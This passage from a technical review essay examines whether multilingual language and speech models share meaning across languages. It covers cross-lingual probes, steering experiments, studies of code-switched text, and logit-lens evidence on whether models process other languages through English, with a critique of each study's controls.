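The remaining tests altered the model's hidden states. Wu and colleagues subtracted Llama-3's hidden state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as using the difference between the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words, with little loss of fluency. In an arithmetic test, the model would normally continue "4=1+" with 3. Adding the difference between its states for two English number words could make it write 2 instead, and it then completed the sum with "+1". At the best settings, this worked in more than 90% of cases.

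These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the shared space, but they show less about the meaning of sentences, because sentiment is a very coarse part of meaning and the sums have almost no grammar. The similarity test is also weak, since a model that registered only the topic and a few names would pass it.

### Testing on a language absent from the probe's training data

Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, applied a stricter design to models that learn from unlabelled audio. Their main dataset contains recordings of people reading the same sentences in 40 languages. They averaged an encoder's states over each recording and trained a linear map from that average to a vector for the sentence's English text. The vectors came from SONAR, a text model that others had trained to place translations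 close together. For each test recording, they checked whether the English vector nearest to the map's output was the right one. With 350 test sentences, guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time.

In one of several designs, they trained a separate probe for each language. Like the separate English and Spanish probes for breathing in, these could all score well even if the encoder represented the languages completely differently. WavLM, an encoder trained only on English, averaged 13% on the other languages under this design.

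The alternative was to leave one language out of the training data. A probe trained on every language except Somali cannot have learned which Somali sounds go with which English words. It can succeed on Somali only if the encoder puts at least some of the content of Somali sentences in the same directions as the content of other languages. Success is easier when the training data includes related languages, such as Portuguese and Italian for a probe tested on Spanish.

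For OmniASR-7B, the largest encoder, the left-out design gave an average accuracy of 33%, against 30% for separate probes, and did better in 24 of 39 languages. This shows that much of the mapping carries over between languages. It doesn't show that foreign recordings are more useful than recordings in the right language, since the left-out probes had far more training data. Another encoder, XEUS, scored 33% with separate probes but only 15% on left-out languages. Separate probes alone would have ranked XEUS slightly above OmniASR-7B, without showing that much less of its mapping carries over.

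For w2v-BERT-2.0, a single probe trained on all languages reached 47%, compared with 36% for probes trained on each language separately. This is weaker evidence that languages share a representation than success on a language left out of training, because the joint probe also had training data from each test language. But once each language's mean was subtracted, probes tested on a left-out language did as well as the separate probes for this encoder, as would be expected if each language adds a constant offset to a shared representation.

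An encoder could match sentences by the names in them, since many names sound alike across languages. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier therefore replaced names in the English sentences with generic phrases such as "the place". On left-out languages, w2v-BERT-2.0 still found the right sentence 33% of the time and OmniASR-7B 31%, compared with 6% for WavLM. Several weaker encoders fell to between 7% and 14%, which suggests that names had contributed much of their success.

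Results were very different on a second dataset, which consists of New Testament readings in 48 languages, with one speaker per language. Separate probes did well, with 60% for XEUS and 48% even for WavLM. But on left-out languages, no multilingual encoder trained only on unlabelled audio beat the English-only baseline. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier think the probes relied on features of the particular voice and recording. The dataset also contains more languages with little training data, so poor representations of those languages may also contribute.

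Training an encoder to transcribe speech had mixed effects. One version of OmniASR-7B trained this way reached 82% with a separate probe for each language and 57% on languages left out of the probe's training. Both figures were far higher than before the transcription training, but the gap between them was wider. Subtracting each language's mean closed most of that gap.

### The language stays decodable

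If models converted every sentence into a language-free format, a probe should fail to identify the language somewhere in the middle of the network. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) looked for such a point by training probes at all 268 layers of six generative models, using the last token of sentences in English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. Averaged over layers, linear probes identified the language with 85.5% to 96.2% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing.

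Accuracy was near chance before the first layer and jumped by about 76 percentage points after it. The jump probably has more to do with the last token of each sentence than with how models sort languages. That token is usually a full stop, which is much the same in all these languages until attention brings in information from the other words.

A model's state can encode both language and content because it contains thousands of numbers. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, measured both in five models. They expressed 18 kinds of reasoning, such as transitive ordering, in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured format. The arrangement of the states correlated more strongly with the form of an item (0.43 to 0.53) than with the kind of reasoning (0.10 to 0.20). Yet probes trained on one form identified the kind of reasoning in another with 33% to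 60% accuracy, where guessing would achieve 5.6%. The test has only 324 items, and identifying a kind of reasoning is easier than identifying a particular statement. Still, the results illustrate well how a feature can be shared across forms and easy for a probe to read even when it is a minor part of the overall geometry.

Whether a middle layer is "in English" also depends on the definition. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* points out that a state can be nearest to one language's cluster while the output layer gives higher scores to words from another.

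Models also represent some languages as closer together than others. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the output vectors of translated words to compute a direction for each pair among eight European languages. After they corrected for correlations in the vocabulary, directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. The remaining overlap followed linguistic similarity, and languages of the same family formed groups. The study used single-token words and output-layer vectors, so it is weaker evidence about whole sentences. Chang and colleagues also found loose clusters by language family in XLM-R's hidden states.

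The amount of training data also matters, though the evidence varies in quality. Kim and Lee found that 16.4% of the vocabulary items closest to the probe's direction for Chinese were Chinese in models with substantial Chinese training data, compared with 3.9% in models trained mostly on English. Models with more Chinese data also tend to have more Chinese tokens in their vocabularies, which alone would raise this figure. The speech results are easier to interpret. From the smallest OmniASR encoder to the largest, the accuracy of separate probes rose from 14% to 68% for the languages with the most data, but only from 6% to 12% for those with the least.

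### Topic, words and proposition

"The same meaning" can refer to at least three degrees of agreement. Take the Spanish sentence "El médico despertó a la enfermera", which means "The doctor woke the nurse", and compare it with four English sentences:

| English sentence | Same topic | Same words | Same proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The striker missed a penalty. | no | no | no |
| The hospital hired a surgeon. | yes | no | no |
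| The nurse woke the doctor. | yes | yes | no |
| The doctor woke the nurse. | yes | yes | yes |

Random pairs used as a baseline are mostly like the first row. Retrieval among thousands of sentences is harder because some of the wrong answers will share a topic with the right one. But ordinary datasets rarely contain a sentence like the third row, with the right words in the wrong roles. High retrieval accuracy is therefore good evidence that a model represents more than broad topics, but it doesn't show whether the model represents who woke whom or only matches words with their translations.

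Even when models represent single words alike in two languages, the reason may be shared spelling rather than shared meaning. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) varied which vocabulary items two languages had in common. Models gave similar representations to shared items whose meanings differed between the languages, apparently because they were spelled the same. When the languages shared no items, words with similar meanings still had more similar representations than words with different meanings, although the effect was smaller.

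### Changing the meaning but not the words

Wu and colleagues included one test of roles, which compared English with a formal notation rather than another human language. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with notation that states who sold what to whom. For 2,233 sentences with two names, they swapped the names in the notation, which made the statement wrong but kept the same words. The Llama models and Baichuan-2 still gave more similar states to the correct pairs. BLOOM did little better than chance, even though it had passed the easier translation test, but its difficulty may lie with the notation.

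In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for more than 275 languages. They took an English sentence and its translation, then generated an altered English sentence that differs from the original in one respect. One example has "The doctor believes the treatment works", its translation into Sursilvan (a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland), and an altered sentence in which the doctor doesn't believe it. Other alterations swap the roles of two participants or replace a word with its opposite or a more general word, such as "penguin" with "bird". A model passes if it represents the translation as more similar to the original than to the altered sentence, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

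None of the models solved every case. Negation was consistently the easiest of the four changes to detect, and the other three had no stable order of difficulty. In one dataset, accuracy was 16% lower on paragraphs than on sentences, even though the alteration affects only one sentence. Models did better in languages with more data in a common training corpus, with a rank correlation of about 0.77 on one set of test sentences and 0.73 on another.

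These were embedding models, which are trained specifically to give similar texts similar vectors, so the scores don't transfer directly to the hidden states of a chat model. The successes are also harder to interpret than the failures. Michail and colleagues produced each altered sentence by converting the original into a graph, editing the graph and generating new text from it, which often changes the wording too. In one role-swapped sentence about galaxies, for example, a tide "looks at" effects. A model might score the original as more similar to the translation because its wording is closer, without detecting the change of roles. If a model scores the altered sentence higher even though the original's wording is closer, it has clearly missed the change in meaning. A useful control would be to pass the original through the same process without the edit.

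Why negation is easier becomes clearer from work on how models represent it. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) found that negating a sentence changes its embedding in a similar way across languages, with an average alignment score of 0.788. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, then tested hidden states in six generative models. They wrote pairs of short sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that were identical except for negation, and averaged the difference between the states:

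$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i^{\text{pos}}\right)$$

While the model translated a sentence, they added $d$ to the sentence's states if it was positive and subtracted $d$ if it was negative. A trial counted as a success only if the translation changed from positive to negative or vice versa, stayed in the right language and kept the rest of its content. The direction derived from English sentences added negation in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and source language, and removed it in 77% to 99%. Random directions typically had no effect.

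The effect also extended to words other than "not". In 44 cases the models had translated a negative Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of them. Brinkmann and colleagues had earlier found that negation features in two models were only weakly shared across languages, but they didn't test the effect of changing those features. Nguyen and colleagues did, which may be why their result was more favourable. But they intervened only during translation, and a model might handle negation differently when it answers a question.

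A model could also detect that a sentence contains a negation without representing what is negated. In Spanish, for example, "El médico decidió no despertar a la enfermera" means that the doctor decided not to wake the nurse, while "El médico no decidió despertar a la enfermera" means that the doctor didn't decide to wake her. The two sentences contain the same words and differ only in the position of "no". The short sentences used by Nguyen and colleagues have a single clause, and in longer ones the researchers marked the main clause themselves and changed only the states there. Neither they nor Michail and colleagues tested whether a model distinguishes such pairs across languages.

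## What do probes of code-switched text show?

With parallel sentences, a model processes each language separately and researchers compare the results. With a code-switched sentence, the model has to combine words from two languages to represent what one sentence says. Laureano De Leon and colleagues therefore expected code-switched text to be a good test of meaning, because the patterns of a single language are less useful and a model should have to rely more on what the two languages have in common.

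Bilingual speakers don't switch languages at random, so mixed text has patterns of its own, which weakens the argument. According to the Equivalence Constraint theory, speakers switch where the word order of both languages agrees. English usually puts adjectives before nouns and Spanish usually puts them after, so the theory predicts few switches like "the white casa". The other main theory, the Matrix Language Frame model, holds that a single language supplies the grammatical frame of each mixed sentence. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) notes that no theory of where speakers switch has won general acceptance. Still, if switching has regularities, a model that has read enough mixed posts can learn them much as it learns those of English. This matters less for mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, than for later models trained on large parts of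 the web.

### Spanglish posts and artificial mixtures

Laureano De Leon and colleagues' final dataset has 316 translated Spanglish posts. Most of their tests use the 254 posts that switch within a sentence, such as "No había visto que he was almost shirtless" ("I hadn't seen that he was almost shirtless"). About half of the tokens are English, a third are Spanish, and the rest are mostly punctuation.

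They also made two kinds of artificial mixtures from the translations. One replaces random words with words from the other language, and the other replaces only noun phrases, in either the English or the Spanish version. Replacing noun phrases in the sentence about breathing might produce "First you gotta inhale el aire into tus pulmones". If models did as well on these mixtures as on the real posts, the presence of two languages would be enough to explain the results.

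Spanish and English were chosen because they share a script, many cognates and much of their grammar, so that differences in script, vocabulary or grammar wouldn't distort the results. But these similarities also let a model match sentences by spelling, which is a drawback in a test of meaning.

Laureano De Leon and colleagues first trained probes on the hidden states of mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R, using 8,000 mixed-language posts and 8,000 posts in one language. The probes could generally tell the two kinds of post apart, but the mixed posts came from a different dataset, so the probes could have relied partly on topic or style. A second set of probes identified the language of each word and did well from the early layers on.

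Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021), in *BERTologiCoMix*, had found much the same order in mBERT. Probes could identify language by about the second layer, parts of speech by the fourth, names by the fifth, and sentiment only between the sixth and the eighth. For Hindi and English, a probe could identify the language fairly well even before the first layer, because the two scripts differ. These results show that models encode which language each word belongs to. A word list could identify the language of most words too, so we can learn little about meaning from the detection results.

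### Grammar: two distances that rise together

Laureano De Leon and colleagues next tested whether mBERT gives a mixed sentence an English structure, a Spanish one, or something in between. Like Chi and colleagues, they used a structural probe, which recovers grammatical trees from distances between hidden states. They trained it on mBERT's seventh-layer hidden states for English and Spanish sentences, then used it to produce a tree for each mixed sentence and for both of its translations.

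No one had annotated the correct trees for the mixed sentences, so the researchers compared the probe's trees with one another. They used graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another. Because this is slow to compute for large trees, they kept only the 118 sentences whose trees had ten nodes or fewer. For each mixed sentence, they measured the distance from its tree to the tree of its English translation and to that of its Spanish translation. The rank correlation between the two distances was 0.83 for the real sentences and between 0.69 and 0.76 for the artificial mixtures.

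Laureano De Leon and colleagues concluded that the trees of mixed sentences are no closer to one language than to the other. The correlation between the distances to each language doesn't support this. Suppose four mixed sentences were 1, 2, 3 and 4 changes away from their English translations, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 changes away from their Spanish ones. The correlation would be 1, although every sentence was much closer to English. Showing that the distances are equal would require reporting the distances themselves, or the average difference between them.

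A high correlation could also come from sentence length. Trees with ten nodes can differ in more places than trees with four, so both distances will tend to be larger for longer sentences. Computing the correlation among sentences of the same length would test this. The lower figures for artificial text are only modest evidence that the mixtures lack structure. With 118 sentences, a rough 95% interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.76 to 0.88, which nearly includes the highest correlation among the artificial sets.

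### Sentence similarity: high for real text, near zero for artificial text

The last experiment is the most directly about meaning. Laureano De Leon and colleagues first fine-tuned the models to score how similar two sentences are in meaning, because models of this kind don't produce useful sentence vectors without such training. The experiment therefore isn't a probe of frozen hidden states. The training data contained English pairs and Spanish pairs but no mixed text.

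They then took pairs of posts and asked whether the similarity between post $i$ and post $j$ depends on the language version. For instance, they correlated

$$\text{sim}(\text{mixed}_i, \text{mixed}_j) \quad\text{with}\quad \text{sim}(\text{English}_i, \text{English}_j)$$

across pairs of posts. The logic is similar to that of CKA, which also compares how two sets of states arrange the same items.

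| Similarities compared | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–English and mixed–mixed | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Spanish–Spanish and mixed–mixed | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| English–Spanish and mixed–English | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| English–Spanish and mixed–Spanish | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

So the models generalised from monolingual pairs to mixed posts. But because the models were fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, we can't tell from this result how much of that ability was in their hidden states before fine-tuning.

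Shared words may also account for much of the correlation. The post about being shirtless shares its first four words with its Spanish translation and its last four with its English one. The correlations are higher for English than for Spanish, as expected from word overlap, since the posts contain more English. A baseline that only counts shared words and matches the rest with a bilingual dictionary would show how much of the correlation word matching leaves unexplained.

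For the artificial mixtures, every correlation was between −0.003 and 0.022. Laureano De Leon and colleagues suggest the models may rely on grammar to arrive at meaning, since the artificial sentences aren't always well formed. They say a proper analysis needs further experiments.

Lost grammar doesn't readily explain a drop this large. Replacing only a sentence's noun phrases with translations leaves most of its words in their original order. Two such sentences about breathing should still be more similar to each other than to one about football. The structural probe also detected considerable regularity in artificial text, with correlations of around 0.7.

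Comparing each mixture with the translation of an unrelated post would also give a near-zero correlation. The most useful control would therefore be to run the same comparison on the same files with a simple word-overlap score in place of the models. If word overlap also gave a correlation near zero, the cause would be the artificial data or the way sentences were matched. If it gave a clearly positive one, the models would really be treating artificial mixtures differently, and swapping one phrase at a time could then show whether the correlation falls gradually or all at once.

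### Which translation does a mixed question resemble?

Newer studies use generative models instead of encoders and address a more precise geometric question. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) paired 955 English factual questions with versions in nine other languages and included a mixed version in each comparison. For a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the English-frame version keeps "Who wrote" in English and gives the title in Korean, while the Korean-frame version is a Korean sentence with the title in English.

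For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the question. Anchor Bias is the difference between the mixed question's similarity to the English version and its similarity to the version in the other language, on a scale that takes account of how similar unrelated questions are:

$$\text{AB} = \frac{\cos(r_{\text{mixed}}, r_{\text{English}}) - \cos(r_{\text{mixed}}, r_{\text{other}})}{1-\mu}$$

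Here $r$ is the averaged state and $\mu$ is the mean cosine between random, unrelated questions. A positive value means the mixed question is closer to the English version. They averaged the measure over the upper half of the layers in ten models. They also scored the models' answers, which had to be in English, by word overlap with the correct answer (F1, from 0 to 100).

| Question | Mean Anchor Bias | Mean F1 |
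|---|---|---|
| English | – | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English frame | +0.246 | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other language's frame | −0.320 | 8.7 |
| Other language | – | 6.7 |

The effect had the same direction in all ten models, but its size depends heavily on the scale. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, unrelated questions have an average cosine of about 0.98, so its value of 0.393 for the English frame corresponds to a raw cosine difference of roughly 0.01. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also contributes a lot to the second average, with a value of −1.011 compared with an average of about −0.24 for the other nine models.

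English-frame questions contain more English, which might explain the result even if grammar plays no role. On average, 59% of their language-specific tokens are English, compared with 40% when the other language supplies the frame. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for two models on questions that were between 45% and 55% English. The gap between the two frames shrank by about 70%, from 1.30 to 0.38 in one model and from 1.74 to 0.55 in the other, but stayed clearly above zero. The frame therefore seems to have some effect, though a smaller one than the share of tokens.

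An appendix separates words from word order more directly. For Korean, Park and colleagues rearranged English questions into Korean-like order and Korean questions into English-like order, without changing the language of the words. They scaled the measure so that ordinary English is +1 and ordinary Korean is −1, and averaged over three models:

| Question | Anchor Bias |
|---|---|
| English words, English order | +1.000 |
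| English words, Korean-like order | +0.647 |
| Mixed, English frame | +0.140 |
| Mixed, Korean frame | −0.625 |
| Korean words, English-like order | −0.876 |
| Korean words, Korean order | −1.000 |

Changing the order weakened the bias but never reversed it. The language of the words determined the bias's direction. Function words probably account for part of the apparent effect of the grammatical frame, because the language that supplies the frame also supplies most of the particles, endings and auxiliaries.

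The sign of the average also varies between languages. In all nine, the English frame moved the states closer to English than the other frame did. But with either frame, mixed questions were closer to English for Hindi and Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, and closer to the other language for Bengali, Korean and Marathi. The sign changed with the frame only for Chinese, Spanish, Urdu and French.

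When Park and colleagues also tried Spanish instead of English as the reference language, the gap between frames was about as large (0.541 on average in four models), so the effect doesn't depend on English. When they wrote 49 mixed Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet instead of Devanagari, the gap in one model grew from 1.08 to 3.74. The questions still meant the same thing, so the measure depends strongly on script.

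Anchor Bias is a poor measure of shared meaning because it subtracts one similarity from another. If a mixed question resembles both translations because all three have the same meaning, both similarities rise and the subtraction cancels the increase, leaving mostly information about language. Libovický and colleagues describe a state as the sum of a language-specific mean and some content. If so, Anchor Bias would mainly show which language's mean a mixed sentence is closer to. One could test this by subtracting each language's mean from its states and checking whether the bias disappears.

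### Pushing mixed questions towards English

Park and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect with a steering method called CANVAS. The model first reads the mixed question normally. In the last 30% of the layers, the method averages the states of the English tokens into a vector $c$, the "canvas". On a second reading, it moves the state $h$ of every token in the other language towards that average:

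$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha c$$

The strength $\alpha$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.75 and is greater when the question leans further away from English.

The method raised average F1 in all 13 models they tested, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points, and tended to help most when the other language supplied the frame. Park and colleagues see this as support for the idea that drifting away from English contributes to wrong answers. A comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B makes that explanation less convincing:

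| Intervention | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.81 |
| Random direction of matched size | 8.18 |
| Shuffled, unrelated canvas | 8.65 |
| CANVAS | 8.75 |

A canvas unrelated to the question produced about 95% of the improvement, so little of the improvement can depend on the meaning of the question's English words. The method may help by making the states more English-like in general. Even a random direction produced 70% of the improvement, so part of the effect may come from weakening the states of the other language's tokens. In the main experiment, however, a random direction raised the same model's score only from 6.91 to 6.93, so the result also depends on how one constructs the control. The intervention shows that the upper-layer states of the other language's tokens affect answers, but not that the model had misunderstood the mixed question and CANVAS restored its meaning.

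### What mixing does to answers

If models represent meaning independently of language, mixing languages shouldn't change their answers much. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight models on reading comprehension, general knowledge and inference. They used a language model to insert Arabic, German, French or Chinese words into English texts, replacing either nouns where two theories of code-switching allow it or about 20% of the words at random.

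Random replacement did no more damage than grammatical replacement, though they had expected it to. Llama 70B's accuracy, for example, fell from 70% in English to 66–67% with grammatical noun swaps and to 67–68% with random replacement. The two methods replace different words, and perhaps different numbers of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. Still, the result gives little support to the suggestion that artificial mixing destroys a model's grasp of a sentence.

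Inserting English words into text in another language often helped. When Mohamed and colleagues inserted English nouns into Arabic texts, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 35% to 48%, and Llama 70B's from 61% to 66%. Accuracy changed little where a model was already good at the main language. The simplest explanation is that models handle English words better than Arabic ones. On this view, much of the effect of mixing comes from how well a model handles the individual words, not from the switch between languages.

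Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, used the same asymmetry. They gave the model worked examples in which a question changes step by step from another language into English, and told it to do the same. This raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy in three target languages from 72.0%, with ordinary examples in the target language, to 76.8%. A plot of its hidden states for Korean questions also shows a shift towards the English versions. Simply telling the model to translate first achieved 74.5%, so about half of the gain may be due to translation rather than gradual mixing.

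A fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has failed to understand the text. When Mohamed and colleagues also told the models that the input would mix languages, Qwen 72B's accuracy rose from 65–66% to 70–72%, above the 69% it had scored on plain English without such an instruction. The hidden states must have contained enough information to answer those questions, even though the model hadn't used it before. The same kind of instruction lowered Llama 70B's accuracy, to 50% in one language pair.

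For *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) built CodeMixQA, the dataset from which Park and colleagues took their mixed questions. It covers twelve languages mixed with English. Four of them also appear in the Latin alphabet, which makes 16 variants. Mixing reduced scores by about 11% on average across eleven models.

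| Version of the question | Mean score of models | Naturalness (1–5) | Accuracy of meaning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 16.9 | – | – |
| Random switches | 14.5 | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Free but natural switches | 14.6 | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| English frame | 14.9 | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Other language's frame | 14.4 | 3.88 | 4.45 |

Native speakers gave the ratings in the last two columns. They found questions with the other language's frame the most natural and the most faithful to the original, yet models scored slightly lower on them than on any other version. So the models' difficulties don't match what bilingual people find odd, although one might expect them to if the models depended on natural mixing.

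Winata and colleagues also found a much smaller advantage for the English frame, 0.5 points compared with the 2.6 that Park and colleagues found. In the Winata tests, Llama 3.3 70B did better with the other language's frame (17.7 against 16.4), whereas Park and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups tested different sets of models and languages, and Winata and colleagues had another model judge the answers instead of counting shared words. Because the effect changes this much with the set-up, it is weak evidence about how models represent meaning.

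### Mixed text has patterns that models learn

The argument that mixed text prevents shortcuts assumes that models can't learn how people mix languages. Sterner and Teufel tested whether models do learn this. They collected naturally mixed sentences in eleven language pairs, mostly from Twitter, and made an altered version of each by translating a word next to a language switch. One German–English tweet contains "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen" ("sing a bit more quietly"). The altered version replaces "etwas" with "a little", which moves the switch without changing the meaning.

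German–English bilinguals identified the original sentence in 76% to 85% of cases. Sterner and Teufel then checked which version each model gave a higher probability. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters gave the original a higher probability in 74.8% of the German–English pairs, compared with 62.9% to 73.2% for smaller Llama models. It also gave the altered version a higher probability in most of the 22 pairs where all three human judges preferred that version. But larger models weren't better on Chinese–English, perhaps because the two languages share no script.

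In most language pairs, the model's preferences were strongest when the changed word was a function word, such as a pronoun or an auxiliary. Linguists have long claimed that such words are harder to switch. But the automatic procedure sometimes produced faulty pairs. In a check of 100 German–English examples, 84 were real mixed sentences with a clear meaning, and about three quarters of those made a fair comparison.

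Both sentences in a pair are meant to say the same thing, so a preference for one reflects knowledge of how people mix languages rather than of what the sentence means. Large models evidently have some knowledge of how people mix languages, so a good score on natural code-switched text could depend partly on familiar patterns, as a good score on English text can.

Further training on mixed text can also change how a model represents it. Santy and colleagues further trained mBERT on 100,000 mixed sentences of various kinds. Real posts helped most overall, but the gains were small and often within the variation between runs. Sentiment accuracy on Spanish–English posts rose from 67.8% without this training to between 68.1% and 68.6% with it. A plot of the hidden states suggests a larger change. Versions of the same Spanish–English sentence with different amounts of mixing formed tighter clusters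 after training, even when the training text was Hindi–English. These clusters hint that the original mBERT had only partly aligned such sentences, but the plotting method can distort distances, so a direct measurement is needed.

### Combining two languages in one sentence

Ordinary translations are usually better than code-switched text for testing whether two languages share a representation. An English sentence and its Hindi translation have almost no words in common, whereas a sentence that mixes the two languages shares words with both its English and Hindi versions. If a model represents the mixed sentence and its translations similarly, the shared words may be the reason, so this is weaker evidence of shared meaning than similarity between the two translations.

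Mixed text can test something that translations can't, which is whether a model applies the grammar of one language to words from another. Take these two sentences:

| Mixed sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The nurse despertó al médico. | The nurse woke the doctor. |
| The nurse fue despertada por el médico. | The doctor woke the nurse. |

Both sentences begin with "The nurse" and end with the doctor. To work out whether the nurse or the doctor was asleep, a model has to use the Spanish verb form to assign a role to an English noun. Neither a list of translated nouns and verbs nor English grammar would be enough.

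Researchers could train a probe on English sentences to read from the state of "doctor" whether the doctor woke someone or was woken, and then apply it to the state of "médico" in the mixed sentences. The training sentences would have to include both actives and passives, so that the probe couldn't succeed by using word order alone. Success would be good evidence that the model represents roles the same way in both languages and can fill them with words from both. None of these studies tested roles in this way, and the similarity scores they report could be high even if a model couldn't tell the two sentences apart.

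## Do models turn every language into English first?

English words and grammar often helped models with mixed text. One explanation is that a model translates its input into English, works out an answer in English, and translates the answer back.

If models turn every language into English first, similar hidden states across languages would be weaker evidence of grounded meaning than they seem. A model might have similar states for "aire" and "air" only because it has replaced the Spanish word with the English one, which a bilingual dictionary can do too. If the shared state is no closer to "air" than to "aire", it looks more like a concept that each language has its own word for.

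### Llama-2's detour through English

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They wrote prompts with an obvious next word. A translation prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" ("flower"), to be translated as "花". In the copying task the model repeats a Chinese word, and in the cloze task it fills a gap in a Chinese sentence. All 139 Chinese words were single tokens with single-token English translations, so the researchers could compare the probabilities of "花" and "flower" at every layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the states of earlier layers.

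The largest Llama-2 has 80 layers. When it translated into Chinese, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first 40. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, even though the prompts contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The cloze task gave the same pattern. In the copying task, the Chinese word became probable at about the same time as the English one, but in German, French and Russian the English word still tended to become probable first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference, since only 13% of their Russian words were single tokens.

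Wendler and colleagues interpret Llama-2 as working with concepts rather than translating into English. On this view, English words lie closest to those concepts because the model was trained on so much English, but the model doesn't need to form the word "flower" to produce "花". The output layer scores each token by multiplying the hidden state with that token's vector, so any part of the state perpendicular to all the token vectors has no immediate effect on the prediction. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the states line up with the token vectors, on a scale where a typical token vector scores 100%. The states scored about 20% while English was more probable than Chinese, and rose to about 30% as Chinese became more probable. Most of what a middle-layer state contains therefore seems to be something other than the next word.

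The measurement is consistent with this interpretation but doesn't establish it. A state could also contain an English word along with a lot of other information.

### Nouns, function words and steering

Single words are a narrow test. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar had four newer models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether the logit lens showed its English equivalent at an earlier layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le".

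The share of words with an English forerunner varied a lot between models. In Mandarin, where shared spellings can't inflate the figure, it was 71% for Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often had an English forerunner, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles seldom did. This counts against full internal translation, because a model that composed an English sentence and then translated it should produce English function words too. The evidence isn't strong, though, because a function word like the French "du" lacks the obvious one-word English equivalent that a noun like "lac" ("lake") has.

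Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards particular topics. They added one direction for the topic and another for the output language, and counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Topic directions from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that in a language-neutral space, directions from every language should work equally well.

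Another possible explanation is that the models have seen far more English than Dutch, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The directions for the same topic were indeed fairly similar across languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* also found that English directions were only about as effective as Spanish or Chinese ones.

### Two alternatives to the logit lens

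The evidence for an English stage rests heavily on the logit lens, which has known flaws. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. This may be why *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* found mostly meaningless symbols in BLOOM's middle layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens consistently favoured some vocabulary items over others. Its word probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. If a model's output layer favours English tokens when it receives states in an unfamiliar format, the logit lens will show English whatever the model is doing.

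The tuned lens corrects for the format. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ so that

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This removes most of the bias, but Wendler and colleagues had a good reason not to use it. If a model really does go through "flower" on its way to "花", the training teaches the lens to convert states containing "flower" into "花". English in a tuned-lens reading would be strong evidence of an English stage, while its absence tells us little.

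The cluster probe doesn't use the output layer. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected hidden states for 100 sentences in each of nine languages, kept the directions that account for 98% of the variance, and fitted one bell-shaped cluster per language. The probability that a state $h$ belongs to language $L$ is then

$$P(L\mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_L,\Sigma_L)}{\sum_{L'} \mathcal{N}(h;\mu_{L'},\Sigma_{L'})}$$

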